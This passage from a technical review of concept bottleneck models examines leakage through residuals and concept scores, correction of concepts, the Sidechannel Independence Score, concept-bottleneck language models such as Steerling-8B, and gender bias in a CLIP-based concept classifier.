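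| Concept groups corrected | Soft joint model | Post-hoc model, no residual | Post-hoc model with residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 38.3% | 15.5% | 9.8% |
| 80% | 96.6% | 74.5% | 40.6% |
| All | 98.0% | 83.8% | 50.3% |

Corrections improved accuracy in every model, but the residual limited how much they helped. Leakage poisoning is therefore different from intervention harm, in which corrections lower accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a stricter standard called bounded intervenability, which requires that once some concepts are corrected, the model is at least as accurate as the best predictor that knows only those concepts. The post-hoc model with a residual falls far short of this standard when all the concepts are corrected, because the full set of voted labels nearly determines the species, so a predictor that knows only those labels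 can be very accurate.

The soft joint model's recovery to 98% is little evidence of how well the model itself reads noisy photographs, because someone who supplies all 112 voted labels has in effect identified the bird. The first rows are closer to real use, and there too the soft joint model gained much more from corrections than the post-hoc model with a residual.

MixCEM, the proposed remedy, shrinks a concept's residual when the concept prediction is uncertain. This works only if the predicted probabilities are reliable, so they are usually recalibrated after training. MixCEM also switches off residuals at random during training, and it averages 50 predictions, each made with different residuals switched off.

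On noisy images from AwA2 with nine concepts, corrected MixCEMs were up to 48 percentage points more accurate than concept embedding models. MixCEMs also did better when the test images differed from the training images in another way. Models learned to predict whether the sum of 11 handwritten digits was above a threshold, with labels for only five of the digits, and were then tested on photographed house numbers. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points higher than a concept embedding model's, but only 3 points higher than ProbCBM's.

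MixCEM did not fully solve the problem. On a face-recognition task with six labelled attributes, correcting all six gave 69.2% accuracy on clean images and 62.5% on noisy ones. In another test, each bird species had a typical background in training and a different one at test time. With the full concept set and no corrections, ordinary, hybrid and ProbCBM models all handled the change better than MixCEM.

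Users with little time could also choose which concepts to correct by how sensitive each one is to image corruption. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026), corruption barely changed most concept scores but changed a minority several times as much. The most sensitive concepts were largely the same for every type of corruption, so a designer could identify them in advance and ask users to check them first.

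### What each position gains and gives up

The results on noisy photographs are good evidence for removing all information except the concepts. But even with a strict bottleneck, correcting only one of two mistakes that cancel each other can make the prediction worse. A strict bottleneck can also make a user's own mistakes more harmful. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models with fewer ways to bypass the concepts gained more from correct interventions and lost more from incorrect ones.

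Accuracy rose steadily as Galliamov and colleagues corrected concepts in their compressed models. But they reported average accuracy, which can rise even if correcting concepts in some orders makes predictions worse along the way. Their results support compression as a way to make corrections more useful overall, but don't show that each correction is harmless.

The theorem reveals a weakness in requiring a separate residual to be independent of the concepts. The residual R = Ĉ XOR U is independent of both the true concept and the predicted one, so even a perfect mutual-information penalty would not remove it. The model of Marcou and colleagues could in principle handle this case, because it predicts for each image how the residual should change when someone corrects a concept. R should move in the same direction as Ĉ when U = 0 and in the opposite direction when U = 1. On the incomplete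 version of CUB, their model was more accurate than a concept embedding model after only a few corrections, when such updates matter most.

Espinosa Zarlenga had already accepted that a model with benign leakage can ignore corrections. The theorem he co-wrote shows that corrections can also do harm, even when the predictor is well matched to the uncorrected scores. The CUB experiment still supports his view that training can make leakage much less harmful without lowering task accuracy. But it is weak evidence that correcting a leaky model's concepts is useful, because the corrections had so little effect. His earlier hybrid with 22 voted concepts is better evidence, since its accuracy rose substantially as he corrected those concepts.

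## How much of a decision the concepts explain

A model can respond well to corrections and still depend heavily on its residual. Debot and Marra point out that a label predictor may make full use of the concepts while also getting a lot of information about the label from elsewhere. Someone who sees "black wings" and "hooked beak" listed beside the label "gull" therefore can't tell whether those concepts were enough to produce the prediction.

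### Three quantities that can disagree

Suppose a linear label predictor scores each label by adding a contribution from the concepts to one from the residual, then picks the label with the highest score. There are at least three ways to measure how much the concepts mattered.

- The concepts' share of the output is the size of their contribution to the predicted label's score, divided by the combined sizes of their contribution and the residual's.
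- The accuracy without the residual is how often the model is right when only the concepts affect the scores.
- The change rate is how often removing the residual changes the prediction.

The table gives all three for some simple models with two equally common labels, A and B.

| Concepts add | Residual adds | Concepts' share | Accuracy with residual | Accuracy without | Change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
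| 9 to A and 8.5 to B for every image | 1 to the correct label | 90% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 to the correct label | 9 to both labels | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 to the correct label for 80% of images, 2 to the wrong label for the rest | 3 to the correct label where the concepts favour the wrong one, 3 to the wrong label for another 20% of images | 60% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

When the concepts add 9 to A and 8.5 to B for every image, they supply 90% of the score, but A's lead of 0.5 never changes, so whether an image is labelled A or B depends only on the residual. When the residual adds 9 to both labels, it supplies most of the score but doesn't affect any decision. In the last row, the residual corrects as many predictions as it makes wrong, so accuracy stays the same although two in five predictions change.

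Even a change rate of zero doesn't prove that the concepts matter. If the concepts add 1 to the correct label's score and the residual adds 3, the model gives the same answers without the residual. It would also give the same answers with another image's concepts, so the random-concept tests of Zabounidis and colleagues are a useful second check.

### Running a model with and without its residual

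To remove a residual, a researcher has to replace it with something. Debot and Marra define a default mode, which uses the residual computed from the image, and a bottleneck mode, which uses the same residual value or distribution for every image. This replacement can be averaged over the training images or learned during training. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the proportion of images for which both modes give the same prediction, so it equals 1 minus the change rate. By their error bound, a score measured on 1,000 test images is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true score, with 95% confidence.

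Comparing the two modes also helps explain a single decision. If they agree on a photograph, the model would have given the same answer from its concepts alone, but if they disagree, something missing from the list of concepts changed the answer.

SIS differs from the completeness score that Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022, I(Y;C)/I(Y;C,X), which is the fraction of the available information about the label that the concepts contain. If the label depends only on the concepts, the completeness score is 1, even for a predictor that gets the same information from an unlabelled residual instead of the concept scores. SIS would be low for such a predictor, because the predictor would lose that information in bottleneck mode.

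But SIS can't detect leakage inside the concept scores. A model with no residual always has an SIS of 100%, even if it passes on the unnamed bit U through the four-valued score from the two-bit example. Debot and Marra avoided this problem in their experiments by rounding every concept prediction to yes or no. SIS can also be high when one label is very common, because both modes may give that label nearly every time.

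### Penalising reliance on the residual

Debot and Marra also turn the comparison into a training penalty. Let D be a measure of how far apart the two modes' predicted probabilities are. The loss becomes

L_Y + λ L_C + w D(default prediction, bottleneck prediction),

where a larger w makes the model rely less on its residual. This is a stricter demand than independence. In the two-bit example, the residual R = U is independent of C, but the model's SIS is only 50%, since without U it has to give the same answer for both images that share a value of C. A strong enough SIS penalty would therefore make the model stop using U, and accuracy would fall to what C supports.

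The tests of the penalty used CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and MNIST-Addition, in which a model adds two handwritten digits. For CelebA, the labels were "male", "young" and "attractive", and the concepts were other facial attributes, which don't determine those labels. For MNIST-Addition, the concepts named the two digits and so determined the sum.

Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS on both data sets, although a flexible label predictor doesn't need a residual to add two known digits. With the penalty, flexible models reached high accuracy on the sums while barely using the residual. On CelebA, more independence meant lower accuracy, and designers could choose the balance by setting the weight w. Corrections to the concepts also became more effective as w increased.

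Some of the difference in SIS may come from how Debot and Marra removed the residual. The models with the penalty learned a replacement value during training, so their label predictors were trained with it. For models without the penalty, the replacement was usually the average residual, which their label predictors may never have received during training. A low score for these models could partly reflect a poor response to an unfamiliar input.

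Linear predictors had a harder time with the sums. They were either accurate and dependent on the residual, or independent of it and inaccurate. This seems to come from the form of the output as much as from linearity. Debot and Marra's predictor treats each possible sum as a separate yes-or-no question, and no weighted sum of digit concepts can answer "is the total 9?" correctly for every pair. A linear predictor that picks the highest-scoring total could solve the task by giving each total s the score

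2s(d₁ + d₂) − s²,

where d₁ and d₂ are the digits. For 3 and 4, the totals 6, 7 and 8 score 48, 49 and 48. How much a model needs its residual can therefore depend on a detail of the label predictor, even when the concepts are complete.

For the CelebA label "young", Debot and Marra compared their most accurate linear models with and without the penalty. Accuracy was 84.75% with it and 84.94% without it. The penalised model's largest weights were on concepts such as grey hair, while many of the unpenalised model's largest weights were on unnamed residual units. Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison of the largest weights showed that weights alone are weak evidence, but here they agree with a direct test of what happens without the residual.

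### Concept bottlenecks in language models

A language model needs far more information to write text than a short list of concepts can provide, so its residual has to supply much more. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built such a model from Llama 3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. They put two parallel layers between the network and its output, one with a unit for each concept, such as sport or business news, and one with unsupervised units. A linear layer combines both to score every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

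To keep the unsupervised units from duplicating the concepts, they trained an adversary alongside the model.

1. A linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the unsupervised units.
2. The unsupervised layer learns to make that classifier spread its probability evenly over all the concepts.

They then tested whether the concept units could steer the text. They set one unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated text with the model, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text matched the chosen concept. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

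| Data set | Steering success, no adversary | Steering success, with adversary | Perplexity, no adversary | Perplexity, with adversary | Perplexity, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 57% | 82% | 59.2 | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 69% | 95% | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| AG News | 52% | 85% | 17.9 | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 21% | 76% | 35.1 | 37.6 | 41.5 |

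The adversary made steering much more reliable and hardly changed how accurately the concept units identified the topic. It nearly doubled perplexity on the film reviews but made little difference elsewhere. Sun and colleagues consider the text similar in fluency to an ordinary model's, since by their account disfluent text can reach a perplexity of around 500.

These results show that the concept units can control the topic when someone sets them to an extreme value, but not how much the units contribute to ordinary text. Because there are only four news concepts, the unsupervised layer must supply nearly all the other information needed to predict the next word. The adversary is linear, so this layer could still hold concept information that a linear classifier can't detect.

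### What 84% means

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) has a far larger set of concepts. It is an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which learns to write by filling in masked words. Its final hidden vector, h, is the sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k combines about 33,000 concepts that an automated system labelled in the training text, u combines about 100,000 concepts that the model learned on its own, and ε is the residual. Because the output layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

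The concepts' share of a token's score is the size of k's and u's contributions divided by the sizes of all three contributions. Guide Labs measured this share at over 84% on held-out text. The company's later technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, gives 85.1% after the main training run and 87.6% after a final stage.

This figure includes both the concepts people named in advance and the discovered ones. It also counts contributions that cancel each other out. If k adds 10, u subtracts 9 and ε adds 1, the concepts' share is 95%, although together they raise the score by only 1, the same as the residual. As in the small example with labels A and B, a contribution that raises every token's score equally also counts in full but doesn't affect which token the model chooses.

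The split is exact because ε is defined as whatever remains after subtracting k and u from h. Any other choice of k and u would also give an exact split, with a different share. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* raises a similar objection to methods that analyse a model after training, because activations can be decomposed along infinitely many directions. Training the concepts as part of the model gives some reason to prefer this decomposition, but it doesn't make the percentage a measure of influence.

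Removing the residual is a more direct test and gives better evidence than the 84%. Guide Labs found that removing it from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, and describes it in the software package as a small correction term. Training had prepared the model for this test by randomly switching the residual off some of the time.

Training a model without any residual had a much larger effect. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had described a design in which only k and u reach the output, though the released model kept its residual. When the company later compared the two designs in a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings, levelled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. Chance is 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half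 of the model's advantage over guessing.

The two tests needn't conflict. A residual may help the rest of the network learn but matter little afterward, or the larger model may need it less. Removing the residual from the small model after training would help distinguish these explanations.

In paired comparisons of smaller models, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* found that adding the concept module reduced performance only slightly and that the drop didn't grow with training compute. But those models had a residual, so the output layer received the same vector h as it would have without the module. The small drop therefore applies to exposing concepts alongside a residual, not to a strict bottleneck. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Because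 those models also had different training data, comparing the scores can't isolate the module's effect.

A high share didn't guarantee control either. After the main training run, when the share was 85%, the company tried to steer the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts. About a third of them never became active at any steering strength it tried. A language model scored how clearly the target concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.07. The average rose to 1.25 after the final stage of training, which included steering.

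### When the list itself is too long to read

Removing the residual still leaves any leakage inside the concept scores. In the technical report's example, a variable called "sports" also encodes gender.

Tong, Salaun and colleagues found this kind of problem in a model with no residual (*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, 2026). The model recognises 200 activities, such as frying and pedalling, in photographs of people. CLIP scores each photograph against a long list of concepts from a language model, most of them objects and places. A sparse linear layer then predicts the activity from these scores.

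The concept model amplified gender bias only slightly less than a classifier that used CLIP's features directly, even though such a list might seem to hide most clues about gender. Bias amplification is how much more the model's predicted activities reveal about a person's gender than the true labels do, after enough random errors are added to the labels to match the model's accuracy. It was 8.19% for the concept model and 8.68% for the direct classifier. The concept model was also less accurate, at 41.5% compared with 44.1%.

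Deleting the concepts most closely tied to gender and retraining did not help, apparently because the remaining scores still carried gender information. The concepts tied to men included "a necktie" but also "clay" and "a mat". An adversary that penalised gender information in the predictions worked better. Together with a filter that kept only each image's highest concept scores, it reduced bias amplification to 6.29%, with 42.7% accuracy.

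The same study shows that a short list of concepts can mislead. The model correctly classified one photograph of frying, and the largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". But 332 concepts contributed in all, and the 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest. When Tong and colleagues kept only the top 25, the model predicted "cooking" instead. Together, the small contributions had acted much like a residual, although each came from a named concept.

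A shorter list of concepts can accurately explain a decision if the model uses only the concepts on the list. When the model used only the 30 highest concept scores for each image, its accuracy was 37.5%. Making the linear layer sparse enough to use a similar number of concepts instead gave an accuracy of about 12%.

### Asking people

Sun and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the name of each concept in their text classifiers matched the texts that activated it most. These classifiers have no unsupervised layer. The average rating was 4.12, compared with 2.75 for a model based on earlier methods. When the workers saw explanations from both models, they preferred those from the new model in 50% of answers and those from the older one in about 29%.

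The ratings are harder to interpret because of how these classifiers learned their concepts. A language model wrote a separate list of concepts for each class, and training set a concept's target to zero whenever the text belonged to another class. A concept from the list for negative reviews therefore had a target of zero for every positive review, even one that mentioned the concept. This step raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average, but it also added information about the correct class to the concept labels, so an active concept may reflect the predicted class more than the wording of the text.

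In a more direct check, switching off the concept "overpriced" changed 2,726 Yelp predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about high prices. For the rest, the language model may have been wrong, or the concept's unit may have responded to something else.

Ratings and preferences measure whether an explanation looks reasonable, not whether it helps people predict what the model will do. Researchers could test the latter by showing the concepts to only some participants and asking all of them to predict the model's answer after a change to the input. For the frying photograph, most people would probably approve of a list headed by a stove, a kitchen and an oven, but few would guess that using only the 25 strongest concepts changes the answer.
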